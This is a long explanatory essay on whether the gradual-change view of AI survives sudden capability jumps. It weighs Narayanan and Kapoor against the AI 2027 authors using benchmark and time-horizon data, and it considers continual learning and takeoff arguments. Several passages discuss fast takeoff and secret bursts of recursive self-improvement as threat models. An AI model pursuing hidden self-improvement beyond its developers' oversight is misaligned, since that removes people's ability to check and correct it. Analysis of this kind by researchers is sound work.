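# Whether the gradual-change view of AI adoption survives fast jumps in AI capability

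## The gradual-change view and the objection to it

The gradual-change view of artificial intelligence (AI) is the claim that AI's large effects on the economy and society will unfold over decades, as electricity's did. Its best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, because they also apply it to electricity and the internet, so it leaves room for AI to change most of what people do at work. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a kind of separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, and with it the "fast takeoff" scenarios in which AI abilities quickly surpass human ones.

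A recurring objection to the gradual-change view is that even if hospitals, law firms and ministries are slow to take up AI, their slowness does not show how fast AI itself can improve. Capability, meaning what a model can do when tested, depends largely on the training method. Such methods include predicting the next word of a text and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. A new method could in principle raise capability abruptly while most offices were still learning to use the previous models. Whether the gradual-change view could survive this depends on what exactly it claims.

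### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's progress from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text. Innovation is the development of products that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use such a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through society. Steve Newman describes their essay in *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts article that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft. His definition of diffusion also includes the changes in organisations, laws and norms that support wide use.

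Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide talk with the same title as the essay, follows a single example through the stages. A laboratory trains a language model that can write code. A company builds a code editor around the model. Individuals, such as a sports club treasurer tracking unpaid subscriptions, then use AI to make simple apps for themselves. The last stage is what Narayanan calls extreme personalisation, which might be a society where people expect software to fit their own needs. He measures models with benchmarks (standard tests), products with "uplift" studies of how much they improve people's work, early adoption with surveys, and the last stage with economic statistics. A good result at one stage is weak evidence about the next. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different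 from answering exam questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor find "speed limits" at every stage. The limit on invention is herding, in which researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect the rest, as they neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that the number of AI papers doubles in under two years, in a passage that their main opponents quote in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. But Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans's analysis of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas struggle more to break through in fields with more papers.

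A model that can do a task often cannot do it reliably enough for a product. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, give the example of a food-delivery app that fails one time in five and would soon lose its customers. They add that the technology behind the web was mostly in place by the mid-1990s, but developers needed another decade or two to realise the potential of web applications.

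Adoption takes time because people have to learn to use new tools, and in risky work they also need evidence that the tools are safe. A sepsis-prediction tool from the medical-records company Epic did well in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Even when a tool poses no danger, many people who have access to it may not use it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Their use rose a great deal when GPT-5 began switching to them automatically, so a better product can suddenly loosen a limit on adoption. Limits on diffusion are harder to loosen because doing so often requires many parties to act together. Factory owners had to rearrange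 their plants before electricity paid off, and air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious.

"AI as Normal Technology" bases its central claim on these four stages. It argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that the process leading from a better model to a changed society is long, so people can slow or steer it at many points. The paper holds that this argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

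### Three propositions

The debate tends to run three propositions together:

(a) AI capability rises gradually.

(b) Adoption of AI is slow.

(c) AI's effects on society are gradual.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from (b) to (c) and treat (a) as secondary. In the guide they say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, just as disappointment with GPT-5 should not have won them converts. They also accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. Still, their point about herding and their rejection of fast takeoff are both arguments for (a). They also link (a) to (c) at the start of their account of speed in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they ask whether progress will be gradual, so that people and institutions can adapt, or will come in jumps that cause massive disruption. A reader can easily take evidence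 for slow adoption as evidence for slow progress in the laboratory.

The first half of the objection is that slow adoption (b) does not by itself support slow progress in capabilities (a). How quickly hospitals buy software has no direct bearing on what the next training run produces. Linking the two requires a further premise, that inventors need experience which only real use can supply, so slow adoption holds back invention. Narayanan holds this premise, and Ajeya Cotra questions him about it in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation about the outside world as a brake on AI development. The premise may be true, but it needs its own evidence, which the history of electricity or the personal computer cannot provide. This half of the objection does less damage to the main argument for gradual change than critics sometimes suppose, since that argument goes from (b) to (c) and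 does not need (a). It is a stronger objection to readers who take low usage figures as reassurance about what models will be able to do in two years.

The second half, which is more serious, concerns the step from (b) to (c). That step fails wherever an effect doesn't depend on wide adoption. The guide distinguishes deployment from diffusion ("deployment is not diffusion"). A company can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people almost at once, while the habits and workflows that make it useful take years to develop. Yet the central claim of the gradual-change view ties benefits and risks to deployment. If a risk needs only deployment, the slowness of diffusion gives no protection from it.

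Kapoor and Narayanan have since conceded part of this. In a newsletter post of May 2026, they separate their argument about jobs, which rests on slow diffusion, from their argument about misuse, which rests on the balance between attackers and defenders. They note that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisational adoption. Writers at the AI Futures Project see the same weakness. They think that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace, and that the adopters who matter most are governments, armed forces and the AI companies themselves, which can start using their own latest models without going through a procurement office.

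So (b) can be true of the economy as a whole even if it is false of the few users who matter for a particular effect. Productivity and employment depend on what millions of workers and their employers do, so the inference from slow adoption to gradual change is strong for those effects. It is very weak for harm that a handful of people can cause, or for research inside one company. The step from (b) to (c) therefore needs a separate argument for each effect.

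### Jumps and steep curves

People usually state the objection in terms of a jump, which is a rise in capability well above what the earlier trend predicted for that date. A natural way to measure its size is in years of earlier progress. A change of slope is a lasting rise in the rate of progress without any break in the curve. Suppose a test score has risen by 10 points a year. A model that scores 30 points above the trend line is a jump of three extra years of progress in one release. If the score instead starts rising by 20 points a year and continues at that rate, the slope has changed. After three years the score is also 30 points above the old trend, but observers could have measured the new rate after a release or two.

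Narayanan and Kapoor's main opponents do not predict a jump in this sense. They expect AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. The AI Futures Project agrees that automation in AI research will increase gradually, with no single moment of breakthrough: "there are no discontinuities in our model". It compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only a little above or below its neighbours. Elsewhere it describes a "profound jump in capabilities", but this refers to the total increase.

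Growth in capability can become very steep without any break in the curve. If some measure of capability doubles in the first year, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first *n* doublings take 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) years. The measure grows roughly a hundredfold in five years and nearly four-millionfold in nine, and in theory it passes every finite level before the end of the tenth year. No real process could follow this curve to the end, because it would eventually hit a bottleneck, an input whose slow growth limits the whole process however fast the others grow. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about where the bottlenecks lie.

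"Gradual" therefore has two meanings that get mixed up in this exchange. It can mean free of breaks, and both camps accept that progress will be gradual in this sense. It can also mean slow enough for institutions to keep up, which is the only meaning that matters for (c). A legislature that needs three years to pass a statute will face a very different technology by the end, whether the change came in one release or thirty. A person can worry about (c) without expecting a sudden leap from a new training method, which is a stronger claim about the shape of progress than the AI Futures Project makes.

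### The joint essay of November 2025

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that appeared two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In November 2025, three of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, joined Narayanan and Kapoor in publishing a statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

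Much of the agreement depends on the term "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The teams use it for systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything people do, only faster and cheaper. Both teams say that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. The *AI 2027* team thereby accepts that when AI automates one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck and the total speed-up stays modest. The team adds in a note that AI may stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. In return, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it were developed and deployed within the next decade.

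That second concession is in tension with the claim that the speed of progress in methods hardly matters. Narayanan and Kapoor reconcile the two by denying that a laboratory could produce strong AGI on its own, for instance by making language models larger. They regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its surroundings, and think developers can reach it only through a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace. This is a claim about how fast the most important kind of capability can rise. Proposition (a) therefore matters more to their position than the April essay suggested, and if the feedback premise is wrong, slow adoption alone is not enough to support the view.

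The two teams' forecasts for the next few years overlap a surprising amount. Both thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems would match or beat human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Neither would be much surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Both thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". They also agreed that governments should build up technical expertise, developers should submit to audits, nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems, and a secret burst of rapid self-improvement would be dangerous.

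The two sides disagree mostly about the size of the gap between test scores and useful work. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks measure the wrong thing, so a perfect score on a software test would not mean that AI could replace software engineers. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think the gap is smaller, and they treat some benchmarks, such as those for AI research tasks, as important evidence of how soon AI research will be automated. They expect AI's remaining unreliability to disappear within ten years, plausibly within five. They also expect self-improvement to cause an explosion of capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to meet external bottlenecks, including a shortage of real-world data.

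Because the two views agree on so much, ordinary news about AI is poor evidence for choosing between them. Rising benchmark scores fit both views, and so do embarrassing failures at simple errands. In the Asterisk essay, Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors write that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the decade, the normal-technology view has failed or is no longer useful. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede, in a footnote to the guide, that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. This second test is more useful because it could provide a warning before strong AGI is deployed.

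In the joint essay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen give median forecasts for strong AGI but no matching condition. Their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, compared with 2028, 2031 and 2031 when *AI 2027* appeared in April. They attribute the shift to events since then and to improvements in their forecasting model. A median leaves half the probability on later years, so none of the three would be refuted if his date passed without strong AGI. The two teams said they were working together on measurements that could distinguish the two futures in advance.

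## How much new training methods have changed the pace so far

OpenAI's release of o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024 allows a fairly direct test of whether a new training method can raise capability abruptly. They were the company's first models trained to "think" in writing before answering. Researchers have scored earlier and later models on the same scales, so the gain from the change can be estimated in years of earlier progress, though the estimate depends heavily on which earlier progress is counted.

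### From predicting text to rewarding correct answers

The first stage in building a large language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that came next. Over trillions of tokens the model picks up grammar, facts and some ability to solve problems, because all of these help it predict text. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, multiplies 6 by 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens to get about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To get more ability from pretraining, a developer needs more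 chips, more text or a more efficient way of using them, and the returns diminish.

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, so if a user asks how to fill in a tax form, it may well produce a list of further questions about tax forms. Training on human preferences corrects this. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and reinforcement learning shifts the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT in January 2022 and later for ChatGPT. It made models much more useful, but developers cannot keep adding computation to it and expect steady gains. The second model only approximates human preferences, so after too much training the language model starts to produce answers that the second model wrongly scores highly. People are also poor judges of answers to problems they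 could not solve themselves.

Reasoning training uses software instead of human judges to check a model's answers. Developers give the model problems with verifiable solutions, such as competition mathematics questions or programs that must pass certain tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, including the intermediate steps, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. Users already knew that models do better when they write out their steps, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) point out in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that explicit training for it began with o1.

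The new method gave developers two more ways to use computation to make models more capable. During training, they can generate and grade as many attempts as they can pay for, without new text or human judges. After training, the model can write more steps for a harder problem. A model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token however hard the question is, so writing more tokens is its main way to apply more computation to a problem. Both methods work best where software can check the answer, mainly in mathematics and programming.

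Reasoning training can improve a model a lot with a modest amount of extra computation, but it doesn't always. In January 2025, less than four weeks after releasing V3, DeepSeek released R1, which is V3 with reasoning training. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 18% more computation in total. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Other pairs in Epoch AI's table gained less. The "thinking" version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025 scores 5.7 points above the ordinary version, while the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google released in January 2025 gained only one point.

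### The size of the step in September 2024

GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the ECI in March 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the record to 130.0 on 20 June 2024, and o1-mini raised it to 136.6 on 12 September 2024. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by 3.3 points a year. At that rate it would have risen by 0.8 points in the 12 weeks before o1-mini, but it rose by 6.6. The extra 5.8 points equal about 1.8 years of progress at the earlier rate, gained in one release.

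The result depends heavily on the baseline. Epoch AI fitted a longer series, starting in December 2021, and found a rate of about 8 points a year before the spring of 2024. The 12 weeks would then have brought 1.8 points, and the surplus of 4.8 points equals only 0.6 years of progress at that rate. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis provides a third baseline, with separate straight lines fitted to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the day o1-mini was released, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line.

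| Baseline | Points a year | Surplus in points | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Fitted line for non-reasoning models since GPT-4 | about 6 | 4.7 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Longer trend from December 2021 | about 8 | 4.8 | 0.6 |

The largest figure is the least credible because it starts from an exceptional model. GPT-4 held first place until Claude 3 Opus edged past it in February 2024, a stretch that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a "record run". GPT-4 lies about three points above the fitted line for its date, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lies about one point below. A line drawn between them is therefore too flat, which makes later progress look like a jump. The scores are also uncertain. The example takes GPT-4's score from an earlier edition of the table and o1-mini's from a later one. Using a single edition for both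 gives 1.7 or 2.0 years instead of 1.8, depending on the edition. The 90% interval for o1-mini's score runs from 133.0 to 138.0, and at the low end even the flattest baseline gives only about eight months.

Measured against the better baselines, the best-documented change of training method in recent years produced a small jump when it appeared, equal to seven to nine months of earlier progress.

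### What happened to the slope

The faster rate of progress has since added more to AI capability than the initial jump did. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Two years after o1-mini, the reasoning trend was about 20 points above where the older trend would have been. Less than five of those points came from the initial jump, and the rest came from the faster rate. The comparison assumes that the older trend would have continued unchanged, which nobody can check because Epoch counts practically every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model.

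Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the pattern more formally. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compares how well each predicts later models not used in the fit. On three measures, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, which showed a one-off jump and progress two to three times faster for reasoning models. Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the jump is not certain. The fourth measure, built from a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures draw mostly on mathematics and programming, where reasoning training works best, so abilities that software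 cannot easily check may have sped up less.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI reported that ECI progress became 90% faster in April 2024, five months before o1 was released (the fitted rates, 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, differ by 85%). The 90% interval for the date ends on 19 August, more than three weeks before the release. Taken at face value, this means something other than reasoning training started the acceleration.

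The method may account for part of the mismatch. Epoch required the two lines to meet at the break, so the fit could show a change of slope but not a step. If the real data contain a step in September, a continuous line has to start climbing before then to reach the higher level in time. Still, non-reasoning models also improved quickly in these months, from 130.0 in June 2024 to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, scored higher than o1-mini. Developers were also changing several things at once, including how much computation models used to answer and how much reinforcement learning the models received. Reasoning training seems likely to have caused much of the acceleration, but the ECI cannot show how much.

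*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) describes AI's history as long periods of stasis interrupted by sudden leaps, including o1, and cites Epoch's April 2024 break as support. But Epoch's fit joins two rising lines, and the frontier was already gaining eight points a year before the break, so the fit doesn't show a period of stasis.

### Time horizons before and after 2024

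METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. METR (2026) reported in January that the horizon of frontier models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year and the second by about 17.

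In METR's older estimates, which Epoch AI reproduces, the effect of reasoning training looks much more like a faster rate of improvement than a sudden jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, and o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes in September. A revised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without reasoning training, reached 30 minutes in October. The reasoning models moved ahead over the following months, with 39 minutes for the full o1 in December and 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025.

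The exact rate is less reliable because it depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days on the old tasks. Part of the apparent acceleration between METR's two reports therefore comes from the change in tasks.

The measurements are least reliable for long horizons. Of the 31 tasks that METR expects to take a person eight hours or more, it had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. Its central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. According to the website Globaia, the longest measured horizon had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. When a model can do nearly every task in a set, its results give little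 information about how much harder a task it could manage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that the tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. Models do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole and not just by automatic tests. The horizons therefore support a real acceleration after 2024, but they cannot show whether it continued through the second half of 2026.

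### Do gains from separate methods multiply?

If one new method bent the curve upwards, progress might slow again as that method matures. Ge and colleagues turn this idea into a model of METR's data. They write the time horizon *h* of a model released on date *d* as

*h*(*d*) = γ₁ · *b*(*d*) · (1 + γ₂ · *r*(*d*))

where *b* is the ability of the base model, *r* is the quality of its reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For a model without reasoning training, *r* is zero. Both *b* and *r* follow S-shaped curves, which rise almost exponentially at first, pass an inflection point and then level off.

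Because the two parts multiply, their growth rates add. If the base ability and the reasoning factor both double in a year, the horizon quadruples. If the base then stops improving, the horizon only doubles each year, and when reasoning levels off too, growth ends. Ge and colleagues prove a general version for any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, slows as the components mature, and flattens after the last one does, so in this model fast progress continues only if breakthroughs continue. Someone looking only at the total may see a smooth exponential for years while new methods keep replacing exhausted ones.

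Ge and colleagues' fit puts the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens. Their model has a lower mean squared error than METR's exponential (204 against 340). This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because their model has more parameters and both errors are calculated on the same data used for fitting. They also measure errors in minutes, so the few AI models with long time horizons dominate the comparison.

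A simpler fit in the same paper uses a single S-curve, with an error of only 27 and an inflection point in June 2025. An S-curve is at half its final height at the inflection, and the best models of that time had horizons of around an hour and a half, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly three hours. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 was already nearly five hours on the old tasks, though with a very wide interval, and the 17-hour figure for April 2026 rules out such a ceiling. The curve that fitted best failed soonest, which is a good reason not to choose between forecasts by fit alone.

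The two-part model makes no such early error, so its assumptions need separate tests. One assumption is that base ability has almost stopped growing. A rough check is to ask a model to answer immediately, without written steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* does this for OpenAI's flagship of September 2026 and finds a 50% horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes. The median forecast from data up to April 2026 was that this kind of horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate for Astra is loose because it scores close to the maximum on the tasks. Reasoning training also changes the parameters that a model uses for immediate answers, so the test does not isolate pretraining.

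Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published a more direct measure of its base models, showing how their pretraining perplexity had improved over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. How much a given fall in perplexity improves practical ability is unclear, but together with Astra's immediate answers, this evidence makes it hard to defend the claim that base models have plateaued since 2024.

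A better argument supports the assumption that reasoning would soon level off. A developer that uses little computation for reasoning training can increase it tenfold without buying many more chips, but only until it takes up a large share of the developer's total computation. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used about a tenth as much computation as pretraining for o3, and between a tenth as much and an equal amount for xAI's Grok 4 three months later. The easy increases may therefore have ended in 2025. After that, computation for reasoning training could grow only about as fast as total computation.

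Readings from the autumn of 2026 do not yet show the slowdown this would suggest. Using data up to 1 September, Epoch AI projected an ECI of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval that reached 174. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The six-point difference equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched the score within days, according to Zvi in *AI #195*. Two scores at the edge of the interval could be chance variation or the start of another acceleration, possibly caused by AI's growing role in AI research, but they are difficult to reconcile with a plateau that began in July. A higher score does not guarantee a better product, though. In *AI #197*, Zvi found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become less useful in many ways, and he continued to use mostly an older model.

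Ge and colleagues could answer that a new breakthrough has arrived and added a third factor to the product. That may be true, but a model that can add a factor whenever growth continues is very hard to refute. To make the model testable, someone would have to identify the new method and date it independently of the scores. The broader point doesn't depend on their dates. Reasoning training sped up progress for at least two years, but that doesn't guarantee an equally good idea in the next two.

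### Why one test can leap while the index climbs steadily

Between March and September 2026, the fitted ECI line rose by about seven points, as it had in the six months before. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so fast over the same period that they seem at first to contradict the picture of a small jump and a steeper slope. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out by trying things, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. These are the foundation's own results. The September figure comes from its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, which the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparison. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used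 features designed by OpenAI, so the surrounding software also matters a lot.

Both results can come from the same steady improvement. The ECI rests on a statistical model in which the chance of solving a question depends on the gap between the AI model's ability θ and the question's difficulty *b*. A common form is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and *a* sets how sharply the chance rises. If all the questions on a test have the same difficulty and *a* is 0.5 per ECI point, an AI model 10 points below that difficulty scores 0.7%, one at that level scores 50%, and one 10 points above scores 99.3%. At 14 points a year, the frontier crosses this 20-point range in about 17 months, and its score rises little for most of the first half of that period.

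The two Claude models fit this reasonably well. Opus 4.6 fails almost every puzzle and Opus 5 scores 30%, though their general ability, as measured by ECI, differs by less than seven points (155.0 and 161.6). Scores rise more slowly on tests with a wider spread of difficulty. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 39% in late 2023 and OpenAI's o3 scored about 88% in December 2024, but the two models are about 20 ECI points apart. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find that models that overtake experts on a bounded test have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at least matching it in one to two years.

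A broad index smooths out these rises because it combines many tests of different difficulty. At any time, some are too hard for every model, others are too easy to separate the best ones, and only a few are in the range where scores rise quickly. A leap in one skill also has limited effect on an index of dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI gives more credit for success on difficult benchmarks, so its index can still distinguish between models that have mastered the easy ones, but it still doesn't follow any single test.

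Practical tasks can behave like bounded tests too. A company that needs software to handle 99% of insurance claims correctly can't use a model that handles only 50%. If success rose as in the example above, the model would go from 50% to 99% in about eight months, with no break in the trend of general capability. A particular use can therefore become possible quite suddenly while the ECI rises steadily, even if nobody has invented a new training method.

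## How large a jump a future training method could bring

The jump from reasoning training in 2024 equalled seven to nine months of earlier progress. How large the next jump could be is hard to judge from one case, and extrapolating trend lines does not help. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that extrapolation cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus because it assumes continuity. The size of a future jump depends more on what present models cannot do and on how new methods have developed in the past.

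### An ability that present models may lack

A person keeps getting better at a new job for years, but a language model does not, because its developer fixes its parameters before release. If a user explains something in one conversation, the model has no trace of it in the next unless other software has saved it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning, the ability these models lack, as the capacity to keep improving throughout a system's existence.

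Developers have partial substitutes, such as giving the model more context (text it can read while it answers) or letting it keep notes in a database. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how a brain-like AI might work, thinks these substitutes preserve information but cannot build new understanding. His *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) uses a thought experiment in which a network learns the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds, adjusting its parameters as it goes. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is trained on the whole process to predict the player's next move, and then its parameters are frozen. Byrnes thinks the transformer can copy the player at a given stage but not how the player improves, because it would have to reproduce with fixed parameters what the first network achieved by repeatedly changing its own.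 In his view, the only practical way to learn what an algorithm does after millions of steps is to run those steps.

Pretraining is imitation of human text, so Byrnes expects it to have the same limit. He proposes a test that nobody has run, in which researchers would train a model on text that contains no linear algebra, give it textbooks on the subject as context, and ask it to go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail, because nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers per token in which to work through concepts that build on each other. The model's own notes would not help, because it would have to make sense of them afresh every time.

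One reader of Byrnes's post replied that notes could help a great deal, because a reasoning model already feeds its conclusions back to itself as text, and reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations it can quickly use. The same reader doubted that automating AI research requires new concepts as deep as linear algebra. Another reader pointed to work from February 2026 by Sakana AI, in which one network generates parameter changes for a language model from its past experience. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning, by which he means learning that builds on itself without limit.

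His argument is stronger against pure imitation than against language models in general, since developers can add other kinds of training. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that continual learning through parameter changes may be closer than researchers assume. *When Memories Get Good* suggests rewarding models for writing short, useful notes to themselves, an untested idea that needs no theoretical breakthrough. If either route works, continual learning may arrive as a series of improvements to existing models. Most benchmarks would be slow to show this because they erase the model's experience between tasks. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures a model's improvement with experience separately from its initial ability.

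### Why the missing piece might arrive all at once

Byrnes expects a jump in AI capability. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he treats the human cortex as proof that a far better learning algorithm exists. He describes the cortex as a fairly uniform learning system and says the design of the whole brain fits into a small genome. Yet humans invented farming, science and computers without any change to that design. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for the cortex's algorithm and have not found it.

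Byrnes guesses that, if they did, human-level AI would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training, and a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. He estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. He says *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same progress.

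He expects such a short distance because language models easily acquire human knowledge by imitation, so they become useful early but then have trouble going beyond what people have written. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. For years it would look worthless beside a language model. By the time it could do something that language models could not, its developers would have solved most of the hard problems, and the remaining distance would be short. They also would not have to wait for new chips, because they could run the new training code on machines they already owned.

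These numbers are guesses, as Byrnes says. The brain shows that a good learning algorithm is possible, but not how soon people will find it or how much computing power it will need. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude. Byrnes also assumes that developers could compress the decades in which a person learns into a couple of weeks, largely by running the training in parallel. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of continual learning, in which each new concept depends on earlier ones, because that kind of learning is the hardest to split among many machines.

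### Why large jumps are rare

The best-known case for continuity is "Takeoff speeds", a 2018 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Byrnes restates two arguments in Christiano's style in order to answer them. The first is that if a much better method existed and was worth a fortune, somebody would already have found it. Many groups search at once, so a crude version usually appears before a good one, and crude versions tend to perform badly. The second is that developers could make earlier use of the advantages that could carry AI far past human level, such as speed and the ability to make copies. These would make up for whatever the system still does poorly, so capability would rise more gradually.

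The continuous change Christiano describes is still very fast. In the version Byrnes quotes, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Growth that fast would contradict the gradual-change view even without a jump in capability.

History gives some support to the expectation of continuity. In 2020 the research group AI Impacts published a survey of 37 technological trends, measuring each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. The group found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. One was the first nuclear weapon, which used an energy source unavailable to chemical explosives. The count is high partly because the researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, and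 because some trends ran for centuries. The survey shows that very large jumps happen, but it doesn't provide a usable probability for AI.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. He offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as ideas that people could have had much earlier, and notes that a million-dollar prize has not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The suitcase is a weak comparison for a field that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The Riemann hypothesis is a better one, because it shows that money and fame do not guarantee that someone will find an idea, even one that may look simple afterwards.

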